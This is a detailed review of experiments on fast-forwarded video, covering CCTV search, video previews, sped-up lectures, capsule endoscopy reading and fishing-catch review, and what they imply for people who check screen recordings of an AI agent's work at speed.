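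Several other features probably made the search easier than real reviewing. The participants searched for one target, which they had seen beforehand. The buzzer symbol corrected them after every press, so they could learn from their mistakes. Each scene came up four times with the same cars and pedestrians, which helped them learn where the figure could be. The figure also appeared about every 3.5 seconds in the car park and every 13 seconds in the street. A reviewer of real footage may wait hours for a single event, and in laboratory experiments people tend to miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

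Every clip was shorter than two minutes, too short to show whether viewers get worse over time. The eight clips took about ten minutes in total, yet Kurzhals reports that the task demanded the highest concentration and that many participants were visibly relieved when it was over. Reviewing 80 minutes of footage at 8× also takes ten minutes, but without breaks between clips or a symbol that confirms each find. Kurzhals also replaced a 25th participant who became overwhelmed during the street clips and then gave every question the same low mark. Replacing this participant was reasonable for a comparison of display methods, but it excluded the person who had the most obvious trouble with the speed.

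On the other hand, the participants weren't trained reviewers, and they couldn't slow down or go back. Experienced police officers who can do both might find more. The scores could therefore overstate or understate how well a particular reviewer would do, but overstating is more likely because the participants knew what to look for, the target appeared often, and they got instant feedback.

The same laboratory later ran a search experiment, reported in *Evaluation of Attention-Guiding Video Visualization* (Kurzhals, Höferlin and Weiskopf, 2013). Twenty-five people looked for a cartoon figure in clips of four to five minutes. The figure replaced a person or car in the recording for four seconds, eight times per clip. Participants saw unmodified video and four displays that highlighted every object, for example with a red box.

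Eye tracking showed that the highlighting spread people's attention more evenly across the objects, and many participants felt more comfortable with the boxes. But Kurzhals and colleagues could not confirm that anyone's search improved. They compared kinds of highlighting, not speeds, so their unmodified clips can't provide the baseline missing from the earlier study.

### What happens when the footage has fewer frames

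Fast-forwarding shortens events and usually drops frames as well. CCTV researchers have studied frame loss on its own, since many cameras store only a few frames per second. In *An instinct for detection*, a review for police practitioners, Scott-Brown and Cronin (2007) argue that viewing conditions can determine whether observers detect criminal activity in a video. Kurzhals cites them for the more specific claim that viewers are much worse at noticing criminal behaviour in time-lapse recordings than at normal playback speed.

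In one experiment with black-and-white CCTV footage, viewers did worse when researchers put a delay between frames. Fast-forwarding breaks up movement and also shortens the time an event is visible. A delay only breaks up movement, so experiments with delays measure only part of the loss.

In Keval's research on CCTV frame rates, viewers made fewer correct detections when the footage had fewer than eight frames per second. If we apply that threshold to the frames shown for each second of recording, a player that makes full use of a 30-frame-per-second display falls below it at speeds above 3.75×. On a 60-frame-per-second display, the limit is 7.5×, provided the camera recorded enough frames. A player that shows only key frames, with one key frame per second of recording, is far below the threshold at every speed.

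These conversions are inferred from footage played at normal speed. Keval's viewers saw fewer images of each event but had its full duration to view them. A reviewer at 3.75× gets eight images per recorded second and only about a quarter of the time to view them. Eight frames per recorded second is therefore better treated as a minimum than as a safe level for fast playback.

Whether frame rate matters also depends on what viewers can learn from the movement. Hillstrom and colleagues describe a simulation in which people identified ships in infrared images as the distance to them shrank. Frame rate made no difference, perhaps because the movement contained no information about the ship itself. To tell a theft from a handover, though, the viewer has to see who reached for what.

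But a low frame rate can also make search harder when the target doesn't move. In another experiment that Hillstrom and colleagues describe, people searched for still shapes underneath moving visual noise, like the "snow" on an old television. The noise disrupted their search more at 5.2 frames per second than at 26. Hillstrom and colleagues think the slower flicker may interfere with how the eyes scan a picture. This suggests that a reviewer looking for something motionless, such as an abandoned bag, could still have more trouble finding it when the traffic around it moves in jerks.

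### Previews with several speeds

Unlike the Stuttgart study, the preview studies tested the same task at several speeds. *A Study on Video Browsing Strategies* (Ding and Marchionini, 1997) used five clips of three to five minutes from Discovery Channel programmes. Software picked 23 to 25 key frames from each clip by detecting changes of colour. A key frame here is an image that represents a scene, not a complete picture stored by video compression. Fourteen people watched the images as a slide show at 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 images per second. Each person saw every clip and every speed once, in random order.

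These rates can be converted to equivalent playback speeds. A four-minute clip with 24 key frames takes 24 seconds to view at one image per second, as long as it would at 10× playback. At 16 images per second it takes 1.5 seconds, equivalent to 160×. Even the slowest condition was therefore faster than the 8× at which many reviewers stop, but it showed each image for a full second, much longer than a frame stays on screen in ordinary fast-forward.

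Before each slide show, participants had up to a minute to read a list of 20 objects. Ten of them appeared in the images and ten did not. Afterwards, participants ticked the ones they had seen, and got one point for each correct tick and one for each absent object that they left blank. Somebody who guessed would score about 10 out of 20, as would somebody who ticked everything or nothing. The average scores were:

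| Images per second | Time per image | Equivalent playback speed (four-minute clip) | Average score out of 20 | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 10× | 16.3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 s | 40× | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 0.125 s | 80× | 14.4 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 0.083 s | 120× | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 0.063 s | 160× | 12.8 | 2.8 |

Object identification scores were significantly higher at one image per second than at any other speed. There was no significant difference between 4 and 8 images per second, or between 12 and 16. The clearest drop came between 8 and 12. Ding and Marchionini suggest there may be a breaking point near 12 images per second, beyond which people identify objects poorly whatever the speed. The finding of no significant difference between speeds in their abstract applies only to comprehension.

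The total scores understate the loss. Participants remained good at leaving absent objects blank at every speed, so most of the decline came from objects they had seen too briefly to recognise. If they correctly left nine of the ten absent objects blank at 12 images per second, an average score of 12.4 out of 20 (62%) would mean that they recognised only 3.4 of the ten objects that were there. The hit rate would have fallen to 34%, while the false alarm rate would have been only 10%.

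The test also excluded objects that appeared in the original clip but in none of the 24 images, because Ding and Marchionini listed only objects that were reasonably visible at the slowest speed. When someone reviews surveillance footage, though, the player may skip an event altogether, and the reviewer will miss it.

#### Recognising objects suffered before the gist did

After each slide show, participants also chose the best of four summaries of the clip. About 70% chose correctly at two of the speeds and about 60% at the other three, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and accuracy showed no trend from slow to fast. Even at 16 images per second, when people recognised few more objects than they would have by guessing, they could often tell what the clip was about.

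Ding and Marchionini had expected the opposite, because an informal early test had suggested that people would tolerate higher speeds for identifying objects than for understanding the clip. The participants' ratings also contradicted this expectation, since they judged the same speeds more excessive for identifying objects than for getting the gist.

The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of speed on understanding. With 14 people and one question per clip, the gap between 60% and 70% amounts to one or two answers, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Scores also varied a lot with the content of the clip. For a clip about the Apollo 11 astronauts, 79% chose the right summary, compared with about 43% for a clip that re-enacted the Battle of Concord. Many Americans would recognise a moon landing from a single image, but to pick the correct battle of the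 Revolutionary War, they would have needed to know more history or see more of the clip. So the comprehension scores partly measured what people already knew.

Ding and Marchionini call their study preliminary, and note that some participants found that looking for objects and getting the gist interfered with each other. Looking for objects meant concentrating on individual images, while getting the gist meant connecting them. Reviewers of footage often have to do both at once.

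#### The North Carolina study

Wildemuth and colleagues ran a larger experiment at the University of North Carolina in 2002 and published it the next year. They made previews by keeping one frame in every 32, 64, 128 or 256 of the original video. If played at the original frame rate, these previews run at 32×, 64×, 128× and 256× speed. An hour of video would last just under two minutes at the lowest speed and about 14 seconds at the highest.

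In *Deciphering visual gist and its implications for video retrieval and interface design*, Yang and Marchionini showed 45 people four previews each, one at each speed. The material was two documentaries and two narrative films. Two of the four were in colour and two in black and white. After each preview, participants did six tasks. They picked out objects they had seen from a list of words and from a set of pictures, recognised actions, wrote a summary, chose a summary from several options, and chose pictures they thought belonged to the same video.

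Speed affected the results on four of the six measures, including the recognition of objects from pictures. Wildemuth and colleagues recommended keeping at least one frame in 64, which would make 64× the default speed for previews. They meant this for people who want an impression of a video before deciding whether to watch it. It is a poor guide for reviewers who only watch the fast version, because they have no later chance to see what they missed. At 64×, a ten-second event is on screen for 0.16 seconds, which is too short for even one normal look.

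Kurzhals also summarises a 1999 study by Tse and colleagues, which gave a similar limit. They considered it feasible to show every 150th frame at eight images per second, which is 40× for footage recorded at 30 frames per second. Kurzhals used both limits as a guide to how fast his own clips could run. He points out that Tse and colleagues hadn't tested surveillance footage, and he chose much lower speeds.

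Yang and Marchionini examined the last of the six tasks more closely because it shows how people can understand something they have barely seen. Participants looked at 12 still images, none of which had been in the preview. Six came from the previewed video, three from another video in a similar style and three from a video in a different style. Although participants often complained that the previews were very fast, they got about 70% right overall.

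Participants had to think aloud as they chose, so Yang and Marchionini could list the clues they used. People and objects came up most often, followed by settings and activities. Participants also reasoned from the age of a car, the quality of the picture, or what would fit the plot. One rejected a dinner scene because they couldn't remember anybody eating. Another accepted a picture with water in it because the video had been about a beach.

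This is a sensible way to decide what a film is about, since most scenes in a film relate to the rest. It works much less well for finding an event that doesn't fit. A reviewer who sees shoppers and trolleys at 64× can tell that the recording shows an ordinary day in a supermarket, but would probably conclude the same if a shopper had put a bottle in their coat.

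## What do sped-up lectures show about understanding?

Viewers of very fast previews could often tell what a film was about, even though they recognised few of the objects in it. Experiments with recorded lectures test comprehension harder, because participants have to answer detailed questions afterwards. They also include a group that watched the same recording at normal speed, which the Stuttgart study lacked. But they stop at about 2.5×, and viewers learn mostly from what the lecturer says.

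### The UCLA experiments

In *Learning in double time*, Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 231 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to watch two lectures at 1×, 1.5×, 2× or 2.5×. A 13-minute lecture covered real estate appraisal and a 14-minute one covered the Roman Empire. Both showed slides with the lecturer beside them and had no subtitles. The students watched online and were told not to pause or take notes. After each lecture they answered 20 questions, some true-or-false and some with four options, and a week later 20 different ones. Another 123 students answered the questions without watching the lectures and got 41% right.

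| Speed | Words per minute (two lectures) | Score straight away | Score a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 157 and 166 | 65% | 59% |
| 1.5× | 234 and 249 | 60% | 54% |
| 2× | 314 and 332 | 62% | 53% |
| 2.5× | 393 and 416 | 55% | 50% |

The word rates for 1.5× are calculated from the lectures' running times. The paper reports lower rates (210 and 234 words per minute), which don't match those times.

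Only the difference between 1× and 2.5× was statistically significant. Murphy and colleagues conclude that students can watch at up to 2× with little loss of understanding but shouldn't go faster.

Students could score 41% without watching the lecture, so the raw scores understate the effect of faster playback. Watching at normal speed added 24 points on the immediate test, compared with 21 at 2× and 14 at 2.5×. A week later, the gains were 18, 12 and 9 points. By this measure, students at 2× lost about an eighth of the normal-speed gain on the immediate test and a third of it a week later. Students at 2.5× lost about two fifths and then half. These shares are rough because they depend on differences of a few points. The 1.5× group did slightly worse than the 2× group on the immediate test, probably by chance.

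The experiment shows that viewers keep most of their comprehension at 2×, but it was too small to rule out a loss. On the immediate test, the 2× group scored three points below the 1× group, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from a gain of two points to a loss of eight (a 95% confidence interval). A week later the gap was six points, with a plausible range of roughly one to eleven points lost. These ranges don't account for the six possible comparisons among the four groups, which make chance findings more likely. When Murphy and colleagues combined the two tests and corrected for those comparisons, the difference between 1× and 2× wasn't significant.

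#### Watching twice at 2×

In another of the UCLA experiments, 106 students watched a lecture either once at normal speed or twice at 2×, which takes the same total time, and took the test straight away. Those who watched twice scored 63% and those who watched once scored 64%.

The second viewing seemed to help when it came a week after the first, just before the test. Students on that schedule got 63%, while students who watched once at 1×, a week before the test, got 55%. Murphy and colleagues suggest that students could use this schedule to prepare for exams, but they point out that a fairer comparison would be with people who watch once at 1× immediately before the test. Students who did that in the other experiments got 64% or 65%, so the advantage probably came from having seen the lecture recently rather than twice.

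Extra viewing time didn't help students who watched once at 1× and once at 2×, which takes one and a half times as long as a single normal viewing. They scored between 60% and 65%, depending on the order of the speeds and whether a week passed between the viewings.

This suggests that reviewers won't understand a recording better by watching it twice at 2× than once at 1×. It's less informative about detection, because a second pass gives them another chance to see a brief event, unless the player skips the same frames both times.

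Participants were also poor judges of how much they had understood. The 2× group expected to get 48% on the immediate test and got 62%. The 2.5× group correctly expected to do worse than the 1× group that day, but a week later all four groups expected about the same score, between 29% and 32%. Students who watched twice at 2× expected to do ten points worse than those who watched once at 1×, but did equally well. A reviewer's sense of whether they followed a fast recording may be just as unreliable.

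### Why pooled studies find a loss

*Watching Videos At Higher Speeds May Save Time* (Moul, 2025) describes a meta-analysis in *Educational Psychology Review* that combined the results of 24 studies. The studies generally assigned people at random to watch a lecture at 1× or at a speed between 1.25× and 2.5×, then gave everyone the same test. Scores fell as playback got faster, and the drop was small up to 1.5× and moderate to large above 2×.

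Scores on the immediate UCLA test were ten points out of 100 lower at 2.5× than at 1×. The standard deviation was about 15 points, so the drop was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, between what researchers conventionally call a moderate difference (0.5) and a large one (0.8).

In the meta-analysis, the losses at 1.25× and 1.5× were "small and non-significant unless combined together". We would expect this if the individual studies were too small to detect them. If playing a lecture at 2× lowers scores by three points on a test with a standard deviation of 15, an experiment needs about 400 people in each group to detect that loss four times out of five, and the UCLA groups had fewer than 60.

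If 16 teams each ran an experiment of that size, chance alone would typically move each team's result by about 2.8 points in either direction. Most teams would therefore report no significant difference, and one or two would probably find that faster playback helped. Averaging the 16 results would reduce the chance variation to about 0.7 points, small enough for the three-point loss to show clearly.

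In *Does the Podcast Video Playback Speed Affect Comprehension for Novel Curriculum Delivery?* (2018), Song and colleagues tested 54 medical students on two videos. Those who watched at 1.5× did significantly worse on one video but not on the other. In *Video Playback Speed Influence on Learning Effect* (2022), students scored highest at 1.25×, with 80 points, and lowest at 2×, with 66. The gap between those speeds was significant, but no speed differed significantly from 1×, so comparing each speed only with normal speed would miss the effect.

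Small samples may not be the only reason earlier studies disagreed. Murphy and colleagues suggest it was partly because some used clips as short as 20 seconds, tested people only straight after the video, or let them pause and take notes. The meta-analysis of 24 studies found no evidence that lecture length or test type changed the effect of speed. But the team calls that analysis exploratory, because it compared studies that happened to differ in length instead of assigning people to long and short lectures. The result is weak evidence that long recordings are as safe to speed up as short ones.

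The difficulty of the material seems to matter more. In a Chinese experiment led by Feng, 1.5× playback didn't hurt performance when the content was easy but significantly lowered scores on a memory test when it was hard. Easy material can hide a loss because viewers have attention to spare, so a faster lecture doesn't overload them, or because nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, so the groups' scores barely differ. The second problem didn't affect the UCLA tests, where even the best group scored only 65%.

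#### The 2025 meta-analysis of 12 papers

*Facilitating or hindering learning* (Huang, Du and Yang, 2025) summarises several experiments, including Feng's, and then pools 12 papers in Chinese and English. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with a small correction for small samples. Faster playback lowered scores on tests of memory (g = −0.41) and on tests of applying what people had learned to new problems (g = −0.50). It also made people less satisfied (g = −0.24) and raised their cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes (g = 0.59).

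On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a g of −0.41 is a loss of about six points, for example from 65% to 59%. A student who would have been in the middle of the class would fall to about the 34th percentile. These are averages over different speeds, so they don't give the loss at 2×.

Huang and colleagues also looked for moderators, features of a study that make the effect larger or smaller. Whether the teacher appeared in the video changed the effect on memory and on cognitive load. Subtitles, country and subject changed only the effect on satisfaction. The result for country conflicts with one of their arguments, that Chinese learners should follow fast speech without subtitles better than English speakers do. If they did, country should also have changed the effect on test scores.

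They warn that publication bias may lead readers to overestimate the effects. Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds a difference than one that doesn't, and pooling can't correct for unpublished experiments. The true loss may therefore be smaller than six points. Huang and colleagues list several studies in which acceleration improved performance and satisfaction, including *Is Faster Better?* by Lang and colleagues (2020). Lang and colleagues note that most earlier experiments had used speeds of 1.5× or more, so it was unclear whether a smaller increase could save time without harming learning.

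The evidence suggests that students lose a few points out of 100 at 1.5× and 2×, and about ten at 2.5×. The loss at 2.5× is better established than the smaller losses.

### How fast can people follow speech?

People normally speak at about 150 words per minute. Comprehension of speech without a picture starts to fall at around 275, according to a 1969 review by Foulke and Sticht that Murphy and colleagues cite. *The effects of lecture speed and note‐taking on memory for educational material* mentions a similar limit of 270. The two UCLA lectures would reach 275 at about 1.7×, but a lecturer who speaks at 200 words per minute would reach it at 1.4×. A playback speed that is harmless for one recording can therefore be too fast for another.

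Below the limit, differences in speed matter little. In one experiment that Huang and colleagues summarise, raising the speaking rate from 140 to 195 words per minute had no significant effect on comprehension. *Impact of Varying the Playback Speeds of Educational Content* predicted that speeding up would do more harm when the instructor already spoke quickly. It compared videos by three instructors, one known for speaking fast, but speed had no significant effect on most of its measures.

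Listeners can probably follow speech only up to a certain speed, because they have to keep the last few words in working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, until they have connected them with what came before. If new words arrive too quickly, some are lost. Listeners who fall behind can't look back as readers can. Murphy and colleagues therefore expect faster playback to harm comprehension more when the material is complex.

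At 2×, the UCLA lectures ran at 314 and 332 words per minute, well above the supposed limit, yet scores fell only slightly, possibly because the slides made the speech easier to process, as Times Higher Education's *‘No major harm’ to learning from double-speed lecture viewing* (2022) suggests. The article also reports that learning declined only above 400 words per minute, but that figure is simply close to the rates at 2.5×, the only speed with a significant loss. The next speed down was 2×, so the decline could have started anywhere between 332 and 393 words per minute, or earlier if the small loss at 2× was real.

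The UCLA experiment can't show whether the slides helped, since every group saw them. *The Effect of Playback Speed and Distractions* (Chen, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments, some with sound only and some with sound and picture, on how people keep up at high speeds. Participants showed no loss at 2.5× in at least some conditions, although the UCLA participants did significantly worse at that speed. In an older experiment by Ritzhaupt and Barron that combined audio with still images, people recognised significantly less of the content at 2.5× than at lower speeds. So 2.5× seems to be near the limit for lectures, but the exact limit depends on the material and probably on the listener.

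Practice is one reason listeners differ. Researchers in the 1960s trained people to understand speech at up to 475 words per minute. Of the 123 students who took the UCLA tests without watching, 85% said they usually watch lectures faster than 1×. Among 53 medical students surveyed for *The impact of lecture playback speeds on concentration and memory* (2023), only two usually watched at 1×. Most participants in recent experiments have therefore been training informally for years, and people without that habit may do worse.

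Murphy, Hoover and Castel (2023), in *The effect of video playback speed on learning and mind wandering*, tested older adults because it was unclear whether the reassuring results for younger adults applied to them. In the meta-analysis of 24 studies, faster playback reduced performance more as the age of the participants increased. Moul mentions weaker memory as a possible reason, especially between the ages of 61 and 94, but also that older people may be less used to the technology. A company that chooses a playback speed based on tests with 21-year-olds may therefore choose one that is too fast for its older reviewers.

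### Distraction, notes and questions along the way

Faster playback could make viewers either more or less distractible. If the lecture already strains working memory, an interruption should do more harm. Queen Mary University of London's *What happens to your brain when you watch videos online* (2025) reports the cognitive scientist Marcus Pearce's view that the brain can usually keep up with speeds of up to 1.5× but that faster playback can overload working memory. Perceptual load theory, by contrast, predicts less distraction, because a demanding task uses up attention that would otherwise wander. Murphy and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to stay focused on a faster lecture because it ends sooner.

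At 2×, viewers may daydream less but still lose track of an argument. The extra effort might tire people more over a longer session, but Pearce says there isn't yet enough evidence to tell. He also notes that people may enjoy a recording less at 1.5× even when they remember it just as well. For someone who reviews recordings all day, that could matter more than a few points on a test, because a bored or annoyed reviewer may stop paying attention.

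Note-taking is a likelier source of trouble. Students who write while they listen divide their attention and may miss an important point while writing down the previous one. A faster lecture covers more material during each note. Similarly, a reviewer who spends five seconds writing down a time stamp while the recording plays misses ten seconds of footage at 2× and 40 seconds at 8×. Reviewers who take notes at high speed should therefore pause first, although every pause reduces the effective speed-up.

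Questions placed within a lecture force viewers to recall what they have just seen. Murphy and colleagues suspect that watching a lecture again is too passive to improve memory, and that viewers may need such questions to benefit. Researchers have begun to examine whether faster playback could make up for the time the questions take. If this works, a reviewer might do better at 2× with a short pause every few minutes to write down what has happened so far than at 1.5× without pauses. For a 60-minute recording, both could take 40 minutes, since playback at 2× takes 30 minutes and leaves ten for pauses. But nobody has tested this on screen recordings.

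### Would the 2× result hold for a silent screen recording?

Students lose only a few points when they watch lectures at 2×, but the same may not be true of reviewers watching an AI agent's screen recording. Such a recording differs from a lecture in several ways, some of which should make fast playback easier to follow and some harder.

The lecture results are probably too pessimistic for the quiet parts of a recording. A limit of 275 words per minute doesn't apply when there is no speech to follow, and a reviewer can speed through a minute in which a page loads without missing anything.

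In other respects, the lack of speech is a disadvantage, because a lecturer can explain what is on the slide and point out what matters, whereas a reviewer of a silent recording has to work out both from the picture. We can learn little from the lecture experiments about how well people do that. Of the 80 answers in the UCLA tests, 51 appeared only in the speech, 28 in both the speech and the picture, and one only in the picture. Participants could have heard 79 of the answers without watching, so the small loss at 2× is almost entirely a result about listening.

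Murphy and colleagues expect viewers to still take in static slides at faster speeds if the slides stay up long enough, but say that viewers may miss information that appears only briefly or in an animation. A recording of an agent's work contains both kinds of material. A form that stays open for a minute is like a slide, and a reviewer at 2× has 30 seconds to look at it. An error message that appears for four seconds is much harder to catch, and the recording has no lecturer to read it aloud.

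Lectures are also planned for the viewer. The lecturer introduces a topic before going into details and often returns to the main points, so someone who misses a sentence can often reconstruct it from the next one. An agent does whatever the task seems to require, including detours and failed attempts, and it may make the crucial mistake in a single click. A reviewer who misses a few seconds is therefore more likely to lose information they can't recover, so the loss is larger than for lectures, except where the agent repeats the same steps many times or the result of a mistake stays visible until the end.

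Students in the experiments knew that a test would follow and could cover any part of the lecture. Reviewers usually have less reason to pay attention to everything, especially if the last 20 recordings contained no mistakes, so they should miss more. But they can flag a mistake when they see it instead of having to remember 20 facts for a week, which should reduce the loss. This helps only with mistakes that are visible in a single moment. To notice that an agent recommended the wrong park, the reviewer still has to remember a map from 18 steps earlier.

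Answering the test questions was also easier than spotting mistakes in footage. Students knew from each question what to recall, and many questions offered four possible answers, so a vague memory was often enough. A reviewer has to notice a changed delivery address without a prompt, so the lecture scores probably understate how much faster playback reduces a reviewer's ability to catch this kind of mistake.

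An average test score also doesn't show which facts people missed. A student who forgets one fact out of 20 may still get a good grade, but a review that misses one event out of 20 has failed if that event is a payment to the wrong account.

Reviewers have more control than the participants did, since they can pause, rewind and slow down. According to the meta-analysis of 24 studies, this would reduce the loss of understanding if people can judge when they have stopped following. The UCLA students' predictions suggest that people often can't. Control should still help when reviewers know they have missed something, such as a window that closed before they could read it, but it won't help when they don't realise there was anything to miss.

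Most of these differences suggest that a reviewer checking for mistakes at 2× would miss more than the students did, at least in the busy parts of a recording. The lecture results are more reassuring if the reviewer only needs to know what the agent was working on, since a viewer who remembers most of a lecture at 2× can probably also follow the general course of a task.

The lecture experiments provide no evidence about 4× or 8×. At 4×, the two UCLA lectures would have run at about 630 and 660 words per minute, far beyond what even trained listeners could understand, so researchers had little reason to test it. A reviewer can still watch a silent recording at that speed, but the small loss that students showed at 2× is no basis for estimating how much the reviewer would miss.

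## What have other professions learned from watching recordings at speed?

Lecture experiments stop at about 2.5×, but in some jobs people search long, silent recordings much faster than that. Doctors look for disease in pictures from a camera that the patient has swallowed, and fisheries staff count the catch in video from fishing boats. Researchers in both fields have tested reviewers at several speeds. At every speed, fisheries reviewers found large fish that stayed in view for a while, but reviewers in both fields missed more of the brief events at the highest speed. Two of the fisheries reviewers skipped footage at the slowest speed, so it wasn't always the safest.

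### Reading pictures from a swallowed camera

In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a capsule containing a small camera, which photographs the small intestine as it passes through. According to *Training in Capsule Endoscopy*, this produces about 8 to 11 hours of footage, and the software can show it at 5 to 40 images per second. Doctors "read" the footage by playing it and marking anything abnormal, such as bleeding, ulcers or growths. An abnormality may appear in only one image.

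Most capsule endoscopes have taken two images per second, which produces 57,600 images in eight hours. Reading them at 10 images per second is equivalent to 5× playback and takes 96 minutes. At 25 images per second, or 12.5×, it takes 38 minutes. A 60-frame-per-second display can show every image at either speed, but an abnormality that appears in a single image is on screen for only 0.1 seconds at the lower speed and 0.04 seconds at the higher one.

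Nakamura, Murino and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of frame rate and view mode on lesion detectability*, tested three experienced and three inexperienced readers on one short clip. Sixty of its images showed an angioectasia, a small patch of enlarged blood vessels that can bleed. Readers pressed a counter for each such image and could not pause. They watched the clip nine times in random order, at 10, 15 or 25 images per second, with one, two or four images side by side.

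Averaged over the three layouts, readers counted 45 of the 60 images (75%) at 10 images per second, 31 (52%) at 15 and 22 (37%) at 25. Increasing the speed from 10 to 25 images per second shortened the clip from 54 to 20 seconds and roughly halved the number of images counted.

The counter probably made the loss look larger than it was. At the highest speed, readers had to press it three times per second on average, and when two positive images came in a row, they had 0.04 seconds between presses. They may therefore have seen some images that they could not count in time. The counter also recorded only a total, so a wrong press could have hidden a miss, and the results don't include a false alarm rate.

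#### Showing several images at once

Readers counted 24 images on average when the software showed one at a time, 36 when it showed two and 38 when it showed four. The clip took equally long with each layout, so each image must have stayed on screen four times as long when four were shown together as when one was shown alone. Readers counted the most images, 51, with four on screen at 10 images per second, which kept each one up for 0.4 seconds. They counted the fewest, 14, with one on screen at 25 per second, which kept each one up for 0.04 seconds.

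A larger study by Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. Seventeen capsule endoscopists read clips from 24 patients, according to gutsandgrowth's *Speed matters* (2012), a medical blog post. Eighteen of the clips showed abnormalities, in fewer than 0.1% of their frames. That share is much closer to ordinary practice than the share in Nakamura and colleagues' clip, where more than one image in ten was positive.

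The doctors in Zheng's study found significantly more with one image on screen at 15 images per second than at 25. They also did better with four images on screen at 20 per second than with one at 25. With four images on screen, raising the speed from 20 to 30 made no significant difference, perhaps because each image still stayed on screen for 0.13 seconds. Detection was low overall, and the study's subtitle calls physicians' performance "disappointing".

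#### Experts were no better at spotting

Zheng and colleagues found that detection didn't improve with experience. Nakamura and colleagues' experts also did no better than novices, counting 32 images on average to the novices' 34, but with three people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. This is probably because experience helps doctors decide what an abnormality means more than it helps them notice it.

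Both results are about spotting abnormalities, and Nakamura and colleagues' readers had an easy task. They knew that the only abnormalities in the clip were angioectasias, which are among the most recognisable in the intestine, and the pictures were very clear. Novices might do worse than experts on subtler abnormalities. The clip contained no ulcers or growths, so the experiment also can't show whether higher speed harms detection of those more.

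#### Why some studies find no effect of speed

*Small-bowel capsule endoscopy and device-assisted enteroscopy* (Rondonotti, 2018), a technical review for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, describes the evidence on reading speed as unclear. Some studies found few missed diagnoses at any speed, while others concluded that faster reading may cause doctors to miss abnormalities.

The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. Nakamura and colleagues counted images, but a doctor needs to notice only one image of an abnormality to stop and examine it. Suppose that a reader notices each positive image with probability p, and that the chances are independent. The probability of noticing an abnormality that appears in n images is then

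1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the hit rates Nakamura and colleagues reported, a reader's chance of noticing an abnormality that appears in one image is 75% at the lowest speed and 37% at the highest. If the abnormality appears in five images, the chances are 99.9% and 90%. A study of abnormalities that each appear in many images could therefore find little effect of speed, even if readers miss many more of the individual images at high speed. The real chances for five images are probably lower, because a reader looking at the wrong part of the screen during one image will often still be looking there during the next.

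Research on software that shows doctors only some of the images fits this explanation. Rondonotti reports that one such program missed 6.5% to 12% of abnormalities, and most of the missed ones were single. It did better on diseases that affect long stretches of the intestine.

#### What doctors are told to do

Professional advice on viewing speed in capsule endoscopy has become more cautious. At a 2002 conference, users of the technique agreed on a maximum of 15 images per second. Rondonotti's 2018 review recommended a maximum of 10 with one image on screen and 20 with two or more, which is 5× and 10× playback for a capsule that takes two images per second. The review called this a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence.

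Sidhu, Carretero and colleagues (2025), in *Performance measures for small-bowel endoscopy*, kept the same limits for the European society and rated the evidence as moderate. They want hospitals to check compliance every year or on a sample of at least 100 recordings. They set a minimum of 90% of recordings read within the limits and a target of 95%. Safatle-Ribeiro, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy*, recommend an average of 10 images per second with one image on screen. Of the voting specialists, 68% agreed with the first draft of that statement and 96% agreed after a revision. An average is a looser limit than a maximum, since a doctor can exceed it for part of the recording.

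The European and Brazilian guidelines advise doctors to slow the video down in the first part of the small intestine. The capsule moves quickly there, so an abnormality appears in fewer images, and bile and foam can hide it. Rondonotti notes that this advice rests on expert opinion, although several studies suggest that doctors miss more there.

Even at the recommended speeds, a reading often takes 40 to 60 minutes, and Sidhu and colleagues cite a study in which even experts were tired after reading one recording. They also describe a newer way to save time, in which artificial intelligence picks out suspicious images for the doctor. In a trial at several hospitals, average reading time fell from 33.7 to 3.8 minutes, and doctors found potentially important abnormalities in 74% of patients instead of 62%. In a second study, the time fell from 51.4 to 5.4 minutes, and doctors had findings in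 79% of patients instead of 71%. Sidhu and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results also don't show that faster playback is safe, because the doctors saved time by looking at fewer images, not by looking at each one more briefly.

### Counting the catch at 4×, 8× and 16×

Hawaii's longline fishing boats take about 12 hours to haul in lines with thousands of hooks. Observers on some boats count the catch and record any protected animals, such as sea turtles. Since 2017, fisheries researchers have tested whether people on shore can do the same from video. Stahl and Carnes (2020), in *Detection Accuracy in the Hawaiʻi Longline Electronic Monitoring Program*, compared playback at 4×, 8× and 16×.

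Their three reviewers had all worked as observers on these boats. They watched two cameras at once, next to a timeline of sensor data that showed, for example, whether the reel was turning. They looked for fish and for changes in the crew's behaviour, such as a different hand position where the line comes in. When they noticed something, they could slow down or pause the footage to identify it. After each haul, they checked the timeline for sensor changes they hadn't matched to a catch and rewatched those parts.

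A boat sets about 2,700 hooks per haul and brings one up every 16 seconds. At 16×, reviewers see about one hook per second, which Stahl and Carnes compare to the pace at which observers count fish on Alaskan boats. They didn't test higher speeds because the player started to skip parts of the video. They also didn't test 1×, so their results can't show how much more reviewers miss at 4× than at normal speed.

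#### Kept fish and discarded fish

Stahl and Carnes treated the on-board observer's count as correct. Reviewers counted slightly more kept fish than the observer at each speed, between 1% and 3% more in total. On one trip, all three reviewers found at least 20 more tuna than the observer, so the observer's count was not always right.

They did worse with discarded catch, meaning fish and other animals that the crew threw back or cut loose. The table gives each reviewer's total as a share of the observer's total for the same hauls, calculated from the counts that Stahl and Carnes report:

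| Discarded catch | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 96% | 82% | 59% |
| Reviewer 2 | 60% | 72% | 39% |
| Reviewer 3 | 85% | 92% | 83% |
| All three together | 79% | 82% | 69% |

Stahl and Carnes present the loss differently, as the observer's count divided by the reviewer's for each haul, averaged across hauls. This gives 1.35 at 4×, 1.28 at 8× and 2.20 at 16×. The totals show a smaller loss at 16× than the average of 2.20, which suggests that reviewers found fewer than half of the discarded animals. A few hauls in which a reviewer found almost nothing can raise this average a lot.

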